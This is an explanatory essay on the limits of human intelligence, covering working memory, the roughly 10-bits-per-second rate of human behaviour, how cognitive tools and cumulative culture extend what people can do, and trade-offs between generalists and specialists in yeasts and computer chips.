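Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now, such as the digits of a sum in progress, and it correlates strongly with the general factor. *Artificial Stupidity* recounts that the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, give or take two. Later work by Nelson Cowan suggested about four. An item can be a familiar group, so a reader holds "elephant" as one item but a random string of eight letters as several.

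Practice helps people work around this limit but doesn't remove it. In 2018 the world's fastest card memoriser learned the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds and recalled it after five minutes. Contestants usually imagine walking a familiar route and placing the cards at points along it. They use their good memory for places to make up for a poor memory for arbitrary lists. Zheng and Meister see this as a trick for fitting an unnatural task into a brain that evolved for navigation.

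### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that almost all human behaviour conveys information at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They calculate the rate for a task from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, adjusting for some actions being more likely than others and ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

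An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word this gives

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

A keyboard offers far more than two choices per keystroke, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The force of each keystroke isn't counted because it doesn't change the text.

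Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation. A champion who solves a Rubik's Cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he takes in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second while hardly moving his hands. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
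| Choosing a response in reaction tests | about 5 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These rates vary tenfold, so "about 10" is only a rough figure. The rates for listening and speaking differ by a factor of three, though they should be nearly equal, since people listen at the pace at which others speak. Presumably the methods allow differently for how predictable language is. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) got a lower number with another method in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. They varied how uncertain a choice was and how long people had to look, and estimated the capacity for controlling one's own thinking at 3 to 4 bits a second.

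The discrepancies are small compared with the gap that interests Zheng and Meister. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, more than a hundred million times a typist's output. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, which is about the output of a whole person.

Zheng and Meister reject the objection that people see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance. They argue that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that people feel they see the rest clearly because they can look at any part of it whenever they like. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei raised a better objection, telling The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepts the result for conscious tasks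 and called it "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University.

The rate also doesn't measure how well people think. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, it counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so it leaves out how hard those distinctions were to make. A chess player who spends a minute choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or a twelfth of a bit a second. A beginner who moves at random every second scores 60 times higher. The estimate is good evidence that people can't take in or act on much at once, but a low rate doesn't rule out very good ideas.

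Why people are so slow remains unexplained. Zheng and Meister argue that most of the gap arises because the senses process many things in parallel, while conscious thought deals with one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all together would have a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first nervous systems steered small sea creatures towards food. An animal can go only one way at once, so it needs to make only one such decision at a time, and human thought may have inherited this limit. This account of the limit's origin is plausible but has little direct evidence, and it doesn't identify what in the brain enforces the limit. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to think in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

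### Why selection stopped where it did

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig ask why natural selection hasn't already given people better memories or quicker minds, if these would help. Part of their answer is that greater mental ability puts demands on the rest of the body, such as a need for more energy and a harder birth. They also argue that improving one mental ability can weaken another. Someone who concentrates harder on one thing notices less of everything else, including danger. For many abilities, the best level is therefore somewhere in the middle. Stimulant drugs, for example, tend to help people who concentrate badly but can make people who already concentrate well do worse, and a memory that let nothing fade would keep every painful experience vivid.

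This is a good reason to doubt that a pill will make everybody cleverer. It is a weaker reason to think that people are near the limit of intelligence, because a drug doesn't change the brain's size or design, so we can't learn from it what a brain with more resources would do.

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg recommend that anyone who proposes a medical enhancement of human beings first ask why evolution hasn't already made the change. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that drawbacks too great for our ancestors are acceptable now. Evolution may have favoured something other than what we want, since it selects for surviving offspring, and a talent for mathematics might not increase their number. Or evolution may have been unable to make the change, because it works by small steps and each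 step has to be good enough to survive. For example, the nerve fibres in the human eye run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. An octopus eye has no such hole, but no series of small improvements seems to lead from our design to that one.

If none of these answers applies, Bostrom and Sandberg think the proposed enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Their rule gives weight to what evolution produced without assuming that it is the best possible mind. The case for the strong conclusion has a gap here, because even if selection had pushed human intelligence to the best level for a hunter-gatherer, that level would depend on what hunter-gatherers ate and what helped them leave descendants, and it could be far below what is physically possible.

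In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026), David Klotz goes further and questions whether general intelligence was much of an advantage at all. He judges survival strategies by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for only about 300,000 years, and people have already invented several ways to cause their own extinction. Larger brains may also help individuals but endanger their species. Klotz cites evidence that birds with larger brains have lower death rates, but that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

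The mammal evidence shows a real disadvantage, but the comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a whole lineage, and our own lineage was also alive 450 million years ago. In his survey of mass extinctions, Klotz finds that small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive and that intelligence didn't, but no animal alive during those extinctions had anything like human intelligence. He concedes that his case is suggestive rather than conclusive, and that living species are a biased sample because it leaves out those that went extinct.

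His argument also can't explain why brains stopped growing. Natural selection works mainly through the survival and reproduction of individuals, so it can't hold back a useful trait just because that trait might destroy the species thousands of years later. He thinks general intelligence is dangerous because it gives its owners more power over the world than they can control, which counts against the strong conclusion about the limits of intelligence.

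### Biology, ancestral conditions and accidents of descent

The limits sort roughly by where they came from:

| Limit | Likely source | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow signals, and noise in thin fibres | Biology: the properties of living cells | Nothing, for a brain made of neurons |
| Energy for the brain | Ancestral conditions: scarce food and long hours of feeding | A richer diet |
| Brain size at birth | The mother's metabolism (biology) and a pelvis inherited from four-legged ancestors (descent) | Surgery, for the pelvis only |
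| One train of thought at a time | Perhaps an accident of descent | A different design |
| Few items in working memory | Unknown | Unknown |

Some limits have more than one source. Biology determines how much energy a neuron uses, for instance, but how many neurons an animal could sustain depended on its food. Only the limits in the first row clearly apply to any brain made of living cells, and whether they apply to machines is a separate question. The limits that come from ancestral food supplies or inherited body plans are specific to our history.

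The origin of the limit of 10 bits a second is the hardest to determine. Zheng and Meister suggest that our ancestors settled in surroundings that changed slowly enough for this rate to be sufficient, so the limit would be a product of ancestral conditions. But if we inherited from early animals the constraint of doing one thing at a time, selection may have been unable to raise the rate much, however useful that would have been. Measurements from other species could help to decide. Birds that fly fast through dense trees share our distant ancestors, so if they act on information far faster than people do, that shared inheritance would be unlikely to be what limits people. Zheng and Meister found no such measurement even for a whole fly. From published recordings of tethered flies trying to turn, they calculated a rate of 0.62 bits a second, but that covers only one direction of movement.

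## How do tools extend what people can solve?

People can hold only about four items in mind at once, yet they can calculate the orbits of comets. The second step of the argument is that tools make this possible. Physical tools extend the body, as a lever multiplies the force of an arm. Cognitive tools, such as writing, number notation, maps and computers, extend thinking. Instruments such as the telescope do some of each, because they sharpen the senses and so give people new things to think about.

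*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu et al., 2023), a survey of how AI systems use tools, lists four ways cognitive tools help people. The tools record intermediate results, and they take over routine mental work so that people can concentrate on harder work. They also let learners do things they otherwise couldn't, and let them form and test hypotheses, as when a medical student diagnoses a simulated patient.

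### One multiplication, three ways

Suppose somebody asks aloud for 347 times 286. One way to do it in the head is to multiply 347 by 200, by 80 and by 6, and add the results:

$$347 \times 286 = 69{,}400 + 27{,}760 + 2{,}082 = 99{,}242$$

Count the digits a person has to remember at each point, leaving out final zeros and any digit no longer needed, and there are six at the start. After the multiplication by 200 there are eight: 347, the 8 and 6 still to be used, and the 694 of 69,400. The load peaks at 12 digits during the multiplication by 80. The person has worked out that 8 × 300 is 2,400 and that 8 × 40 is 320, but hasn't yet added them, and so is holding 347, 86, 694, 24 and 32. Even if each number counts as a single item, there are five, one more than Cowan's estimate of what working memory can hold.

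If the question is printed, 347 and 286 stay in view and the person has to remember at most nine digits at once. Doing the whole sum on paper reduces that to three. To multiply 347 by 6, for example, the person works out 6 × 7 = 42, writes the 2, and remembers the 4 while working out 6 × 4 = 24. The notation matters as much as the paper. In Roman numerals the question is CCCXLVII times CCLXXXVI, which has no columns for units, tens and hundreds, so the usual written method won't work.

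A calculator needs eight key presses, and a person copying the question from a page can do it one digit at a time.

| Method | Most digits held at once | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| In the head, question heard | 12 | Times tables and a way to split the sum |
| In the head, question in view | 9 | The same |
| On paper | 3 | Times tables and the written method |
| On a calculator | 1 | Which keys to press |

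The exact counts depend on the method. For example, someone can work out 347 × 286 by calculating 350 × 286 = 100,100 and subtracting 3 × 286 = 858, which leaves less to remember. But whatever the method, a person using paper still has to do the arithmetic and only avoids having to hold the digits in memory. Someone who can solve the problem on paper but not in their head therefore already understands multiplication. A calculator does the arithmetic too, so its user may never have learned any.

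### Children, apes and sticks

Hardly anyone who does this sum could have invented the notation, let alone the calculator. Both are products of cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique built up over generations beyond what one person could invent. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes this process as a ratchet because each generation adds to what earlier ones devised.

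One possible reason people have so much more of this than other apes is that human brains are better at everything. Another is that people are especially good at learning from one another, and acquire most of their other skills that way. To test these explanations, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as the experimenter moved it between cups. Six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do. If human brains were better at everything, the children should have outperformed the apes by about as much on both kinds of task.

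| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Telling from a rattle where food is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

In the stick test, two-and-a-half-year-old children were much worse than chimpanzees at using a simple tool, though each participant had only one try. Human adults depend on tools more than any other animal does, so most of what makes people good with tools must develop after that age.

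Copying accounts for a large part of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks, which shrinks from 38 points to about 20 without it. The children also beat both ape species at the three causal tasks that required a judgement before they touched anything. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be a much more general ability than one specific to culture.

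The main objection is that the children and the apes differed in more than species. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) points out that the apes were in cages, that the children had grown up among people who point at things and hand them over, and that the apes were up to 21 years old. It also re-examines an earlier experiment that included two apes raised by people from an early age. Those two did about as well as children at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Two apes are very few, but their upbringing makes them the right kind to compare with children. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* reports that dogs followed pointing worse from behind a barrier, while young children succeeded with or without one. The cages could therefore have lowered the apes' scores, even if they wouldn't have affected the children's.

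Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) warn in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* that tests like these, designed around human skills, may miss what other animals can do. They gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes despite their smaller brains. Parrots later matched chimpanzees on the social tasks, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, though they were often only guessing. It still seems safe to say that small children copy people far more readily than captive apes do, but it is much less certain how much of that difference is inborn.

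### A wheel that got faster

*Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (Arizona State University, 2019) notes that people spread into a wider range of habitats than any other species by developing specialised tools, such as kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon. Most scholars attribute this to intelligence, arguing that people can work out what each place requires because they understand causes. Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested a rival explanation, that good designs accumulate through many small improvements that nobody needs to understand.

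The experiment used a wheel that rolled down a track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. Two things affect the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it starts rolling faster if it is top-heavy when released. French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed their last two settings, with the speeds, to the next student in the chain. Each student's payment depended partly on how well the next student did.

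The average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. As a test of understanding, each student also predicted which wheel would win in each of ten pairs. The first students got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth got 4.5, so understanding, as measured by this test, did not improve.

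In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. This made little difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. The 32 who got a theory about just one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the other factor.

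Researchers in Lyon thought the prediction test was faulty because it let students answer that the two wheels would tie, which was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that all three answers were equally common would lose about a third of the marks. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

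Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels again got faster. Their speed was unrelated to scores on the original kind of prediction test, but it was related to the quality of people's written theories. That quality rose over the first four generations and fell in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original experiment trained people to build wheels and then tested them on comparing wheels. They also doubt that any version of the experiment reveals much about prehistory, since students moving sliders on a screen for half an hour have little in common with hunters who spend their lives making and using bows.

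The number of possible wheels is a simpler reason to doubt that the students were guessing at random. Each of the four weights had 12 possible positions, which gives $12^4 = 20{,}736$ different wheels, and a whole chain of students tried only 25. They could hardly have come so close to the best speed without some idea of where to look. The anthropologist Olivier Morin made a similar point in the Scientific American article *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. He noted that the students avoided settings that were bad in both respects, and said that imperfect understanding is still understanding.

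Real toolmakers seem to be in the same position. Hadza bow-makers, who depend on their bows for food, understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others, and appear to follow custom in some important choices. A tool can therefore work well even if no one fully understands why, so we can't judge its makers' intelligence from the tool alone.

### From stone flakes to harpoons

The archaeological record shows the same accumulation on a much longer scale. From about 2.6 million years ago, Oldowan toolmakers struck stones together to break off sharp flakes for cutting. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the record from African sites long enough to suggest that the skill ever died out. That is consistent with either an unbroken tradition or constant rediscovery, and *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate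 cultural transmission* argues that early toolmakers didn't need to learn the technique from others.

The Acheulean hand axe, which came later, was also a tool for many jobs. Toolmakers then added more specialised tools, which did not immediately replace the older ones. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. In that period toolmakers made stone tools that are very hard to learn to make alone, and fixed stone heads to wooden handles to make spears and hammers. Making such a spear requires preparing each part and the glue separately.

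Researchers can measure a toolkit's complexity by counting its tools and the different parts in each, or by looking at how the work is organised. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* takes the second approach, counting the levels of nested sub-tasks in striking a flake. The Oldowan method has four levels. The late Acheulean method has six, because the toolmaker first has to prepare the edge that the hammer will hit, a job with its own steps. These measures work for particular techniques, but *Complexity and technological evolution* raises doubts that any existing dataset can test whether technology in general becomes more complex. For example, the family trees researchers have drawn up for canoes, bicycles and musical instruments record which design came from which, but contain no direct information on complexity.

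People can develop more complex toolkits without a new kind of brain. Greenland's earliest peoples lived there for a couple of thousand years, and their surviving equipment shows few signs of innovation. The Thule, who arrived around 1200, had large open boats called umiaks, a greater variety of harpoons, and more designs for kayaks and clothing. *Veiled agency?* discusses the suggestion that play contributed to this difference, since Thule children had toys and miniature tools and the earlier children apparently did not. Both populations were *Homo sapiens*, so the difference in their toolkits is far more likely to be cultural than biological.

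Learning to make tools can in turn change the brain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* cites brain scans of modern people who trained in making stone tools, which showed structural changes in the connections between two regions of the cortex. What a person's brain can do therefore depends partly on which tools they grew up with.

### The falcon and the whale

People who think the human mind is narrow take this evidence to show that we need tools because our brains are bad at most things outside the small range of tasks our ancestors faced. Multiplying three-digit numbers overloads us, a toddler does worse with a stick than a chimpanzee, and students can improve a wheel that they can't fully explain. On this view, the competence lies in the tools and the culture that preserves them, and each tool is also specialised because its design involves trade-offs.

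Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would destroy humanity, draw the opposite conclusion. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the book's website, they observe that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface, but neither could survive doing what the other does. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in aircraft and submersibles they designed. Natural selection never rewarded our ancestors for doing either, and they rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the ability must come from a versatile mind.

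Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human intelligence is not universal and that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. They suggest judging a mind by how much it can learn rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice moves to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can get anywhere and could even help plan the streets of another town.

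The falcon argument overstates what one person can invent alone. Nobody designed an aeroplane from scratch, and a person who grew up alone probably wouldn't reinvent even the spear. Even Beth relies on a map, a cognitive tool that somebody else made. But the argument only requires that people can learn to make and use tools that others designed. A baby born in the Arctic and brought up in the Amazon would learn to build weirs instead of kayaks, and could learn to fly a plane in either place. Culture can supply designs only to a brain that is able to learn them. Cats, for example, have lived among human tools for thousands of years without learning to use any.

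Needing a tool is also poor evidence that people can solve only a narrow range of problems. Someone who needs paper to multiply has too little memory to do it unaided, and more memory would help with nearly every kind of problem. People can also believe that the mind has specialised mechanisms without believing that its range is narrow. Some defenders of massive modularity credit people with an "improvisational intelligence" that other animals lack.

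Evidence about how cognitive tools work could decide between the two readings. If the mind is narrow, tools should work mainly by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, as memory champions do when they place cards along an imagined route. People should then make little progress where no such translation exists. Mathematicians seem to be a counterexample, because they calculate in ten dimensions, which nobody can picture. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that they are only moving symbols around a page, and that people evolved to move small objects. But if that counts as translation, it is hard to think of a tool that doesn't involve it, and the narrow reading no longer predicts anything.

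Researchers could better test understanding by giving the last student in a wheel chain a different device that obeys the same physics. A student who understood the good settings passed down the chain would have an advantage over one who had only inherited them and had to start again. Existing results on transfer conflict. In Lyon, practice with the wheel improved people's predictions about other wheels, but in Gothenburg it apparently did not.

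Researchers can also withhold part of the inherited design and see whether learners can fill the gap. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes an experiment with incomplete information and concludes that reasoning helps learners arrive at good designs. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that people could make baskets, and improve them, with no one to learn from. Baskets are simple, however, and nobody expects the same result with a kayak. The evidence so far suggests that people are versatile at learning and adapting tools but much weaker at inventing complicated ones alone. That is enough to reject the idea that tools merely make up for a narrow mind, but it does not affect the weak conclusion.

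### What the user still has to do

Most of the children in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment had a suitable stick and still didn't get the reward. Tools vary greatly in how much they require of their users. Qin and colleagues describe a scheme with three levels. Someone walking down a covered passage in the rain uses a tool without having to think about it. Driving a car takes active control. Cooking a new dish requires choosing suitable tools and understanding what each will do.

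A calculator makes it easy to work out 347 × 286, but the user still has to know that the problem calls for multiplication and notice any mistakes. Rounding the numbers to 350 × 300 gives 105,000, so an answer of 992,420 must be wrong. Rounding wouldn't catch the mistake if the user typed 374 instead of 347, because the result, 106,964, is also close to 105,000. Checking the last digit would catch it, because 7 × 6 is 42 and the right answer must therefore end in 2. Both checks require the user to do some of the arithmetic that the calculator was meant to do.

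Other tools can do some of this work, and AI systems now choose and operate tools themselves. But people who can't check a tool they rely on have to trust whoever made it, much as the wheel students trusted the settings they inherited. That trust is often sensible, and it lets people use answers they could not have found, but it doesn't make them understand those answers. Whether tools could remove every limit on human understanding remains open.

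## Why is there no tool that is best at everything?

A folding pocketknife with enough attachments could do nearly every small job in a house, but a carpenter's saw would cut a plank faster than the knife's saw attachment. Such a tool is consistent with the third step of the argument, which is only that no tool is best at every job. Similarly, an ordinary computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, but an engineer could design a faster machine for most demanding programs.

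Kelly bases his case on what he calls an engineering maxim, "You cannot optimize every dimension", which he applies to everything "made or born". He grants that somebody could invent a mind that, like a Swiss army knife, does many things passably and none very well. He cites machinery as evidence. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class outrun, outlift and outcut people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This may only show that nobody wanted such a machine, since a builder who needs to lift beams and cut steel buys a crane and a cutter.

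Hoel's "superorganism", the creature that would be fittest everywhere, is the same idea in biology. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* uses biologists' name for such a creature, a "Darwinian demon", and attributes its absence to trade-offs. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel says we can define the superorganism but not construct it. He also makes a much stronger claim, that any gain in fitness in one environment probably has to reduce fitness in others. The superorganism is impossible if even two environments demand incompatible bodies. The stronger claim would also rule out a creature that was only fitter than a particular rival in every environment, which is the kind that matters for AI.

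### Budgets and frontiers

Suppose a designer has a fixed amount of a resource, such as energy, brain cells or chip area, to divide between two unrelated tasks. Let skill at each task be the square root of the resources given to it, so doubling a skill takes four times the resources. With 10 units, a specialist scores $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ on one task and zero on the other. A generalist that splits the units evenly scores $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ on each.

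| Design | Units | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 10 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Specialist in B | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Generalist | 10 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Generalist | 20 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Generalist | 40 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Specialist in A | 40 | 6.32 | 0 |

With 10 units each, the specialists do better than the generalist at their own tasks, as Kelly would expect. With 20 units, the generalist matches both 10-unit specialists, and with 40 it beats them both. It still isn't the best design for either task, because a specialist with 40 units would score 6.32. So the trade-off limits the generalist when all designs have the same budget, but it doesn't limit what a larger budget can achieve.

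For a budget of $R$ units, the best available pairs of scores $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$a^2 + b^2 = R$$

This curve is a quarter circle. Biologists and engineers call this kind of trade-off curve a *Pareto front* or trade-off frontier. A design on the curve can get better at one task only by getting worse at the other. Extra resources move the whole curve outwards.

A design can also lie inside the curve. If someone uses 10 units of resources badly and scores only 1.5 on each task, 4.5 units used well would give the same scores ($1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$). They could raise both scores to 2.24 with the same 10 units. The human eye, with its avoidable blind spot, may be such a design. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay suggests that humans as a whole could be far inside the curve, in which case a different mind could beat us at everything with the same resources.

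The same reader notes that software can rearrange itself for the task at hand. In the example, a system that could move all 10 units to whichever task came next would score 3.16 on either task, but not on both at once. A hand axe can't be rearranged this way, and a brain can rearrange itself only to some extent.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. In the example, 10 units spread over 1,000 tasks would give a skill of only 0.1 at each. This is a good reason to think that universal intelligence is out of reach. It is less of a problem for a machine that only has to do what people do, since the range of those tasks is limited and many of them overlap.

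A generalist does much better when the tasks overlap. Suppose 6 of the 10 units go on something that helps with both tasks, such as a better memory, and the other 4 are split equally between them. Each task then benefits from 8 units, and the generalist scores $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$ on both, not far short of the specialist's 3.16. How much a generalist loses therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which Kelly's maxim doesn't specify.

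### Do specialist species beat generalists?

Ecologists have long had a reason to think that breadth has drawbacks. Visher and Boots (2020) recount in *The problem of mediocre generalists* that Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a flexible generalist. Conditions vary everywhere, and a generalist can live in more of them. If breadth had no drawbacks, generalists should have crowded out the specialists, but specialists are still common.

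Goldfeder and colleagues cite two reviews on what a generalist might give up. Futuyma and Moreno (1988) argued that getting better in one niche often means getting worse in others, so selection tends to favour designs tuned to local conditions. Forister and colleagues (2012) argued that a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?* describes the trade-off expected in pests that live on plants. A specialist finds its host quickly and gets past the plant's defences, but it risks dying out if it can't find that host. The usual genetic explanation is that a gene variant that helps on one host is harmful on another.

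A small loss of skill at each task wouldn't be enough to favour specialists over generalists. Visher and Boots report that in models of parasites with two types of host, specialists evolve when a generalist would be less than half as fit on each host as that host's specialist. In the square-root example, the generalist keeps 71 per cent of the specialist's skill, so by this standard the generalist would have the advantage even with the same total resources.

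Biologists have often failed to find a disadvantage to being a generalist when they tried to measure it. *Understanding specialism when the jack of all trades can be the master of all* (Remold, 2012) describes "no-cost generalism", in which generalists are as fit as specialists in environments that both use. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* compared a specialist plant with a generalist relative under different levels of light and crowding. In both species, the genotypes that did well in one set of conditions could also do well in others. *A social niche breadth score reveals niche range strategies of generalists* found that generalist microbes tend to dominate specialists locally, and that generalists double in number faster within a sample.

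Opulente, LaBella and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test so far, in *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts*. They measured how fast 853 yeast strains grew on each of 18 carbon sources, mostly sugars, and classed 110 as specialists and 95 as generalists. They then ranked the growth rates on each carbon source. If being a specialist or a generalist made no difference, about a quarter of each group's rates should fall in the fastest quarter.

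| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Foods used, out of 18 (median) | 4 | 12 |
| Growth rates in the fastest quarter | 15% | 33% |
| Growth rates in the slowest quarter | 38% | 20% |
| Strains in the fastest quarter on their best food | 9% | 43% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that specialists are masters of their trade, because it compares each strain on the food that suits it best. No specialist held the record on any of the 18 foods. Chris Todd Hittinger, who helped to lead the project, told the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center that the result "really, really surprised us" (*These Jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too*).

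The generalists did have more genes, about 36 for each additional food. At that rate, going from 4 foods to 12 would take about 288 more genes, only 5 per cent of the 5,908 that a yeast in the study had on average. The increase may be small partly because the chemical pathways for different foods share enzymes, much as the two tasks above shared a memory.

If breadth has so few drawbacks, it is odd that some yeasts are specialists. Hittinger doesn't think his team has settled this. One possibility is that yeasts lose genes by accident, and the loss can spread when the gene isn't essential where they live. Specialists would then keep arising from generalists without being better at anything. Visher and Boots describe a related theory, in which a generalist could in principle match every specialist, but selection can't maintain all its abilities because each generation meets only one environment.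 Under either theory, breadth is hard to maintain even though the abilities don't compete for resources, so this isn't a trade-off.

Defenders of trade-offs can reasonably reply that trade-offs are easy to miss. Laboratory yeasts have plenty of food, and a disadvantage that would matter in soil or in an insect's gut may not show up in a dish. Organisms may also be too far inside the frontier to have reached the point where getting better at one task means getting worse at another. Visher and Boots cite research on yeast metabolism that found this pattern, in which specialists were best at each function, no strain could cross the frontier, and many genotypes lay below it.

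*Trade-Offs Predicted by Metabolic Network Structure Give Rise to Evolutionary Specialization* describes an experiment in which microbes evolved towards the frontier, where getting better at one task means getting worse at another. As populations adapted to the sugar galactose, some at first improved without growing worse on fructose, another sugar, while others did grow worse on it. After that, growth on galactose improved only when growth on fructose declined. When the researchers supplied both sugars, no generalist evolved.

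Biology does have trade-offs, but Hoel's stronger claim looks wrong, because organisms often improve in one environment without getting worse in others. His claim that there can be no superorganism still stands, since even the most versatile yeast in the study grew on only 17 of the 18 foods. None of this evidence measures intelligence, and mental abilities may share more or less machinery than sugar metabolism does.

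### General and specialised chips

Specialised chips are better evidence for Kelly's maxim, because their designers can say what they gave up. A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs a computer's ordinary programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once, which suits images and neural networks. In 2015 Google began using the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip it built to run trained neural networks.

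Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain the Tensor Processing Unit's speed in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, so the designers filled a quarter of the chip with a grid of 65,536 units that do only that. The units work with small whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for a trained network. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed for more precise numbers. The designers also left out most of the circuits that CPUs use to predict what a program will need next, and control circuits took up 2 per cent of the chip.

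On Google's own neural networks, the TPU was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than a CPU or GPU of the time, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. In exchange, it had only about a dozen instructions and could not fetch them itself. It ran at a quarter of its full speed on 16-bit numbers, and Google kept using GPUs for training.

The TPU beat every chip it was tested against, but it was still far from its own limits on both speed and work per watt. Google had designed and installed it in 15 months, and slow memory held back four of the six networks in the test. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the GPU's type of memory would have tripled the TPU's speed and also increased the work it did per watt.

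Whether the TPU counts as narrow depends on whether one considers its operations or its uses. It does one kind of arithmetic, but programs for speech recognition, translation, image recognition and playing Go all use that arithmetic.

For AI work, the GPU is now the general-purpose option and newer chips are the specialists. *From LLM to Silicon (2026)* compares published speeds for one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single user:

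| Chip | Tokens per second | Power in watts | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (GPU) | 353 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
| Groq | 594 | 300 (estimate) | 2.0 |
| Cerebras | 1,981 | 15,000 (estimate) | 0.13 |
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | 250 | 67.8 |

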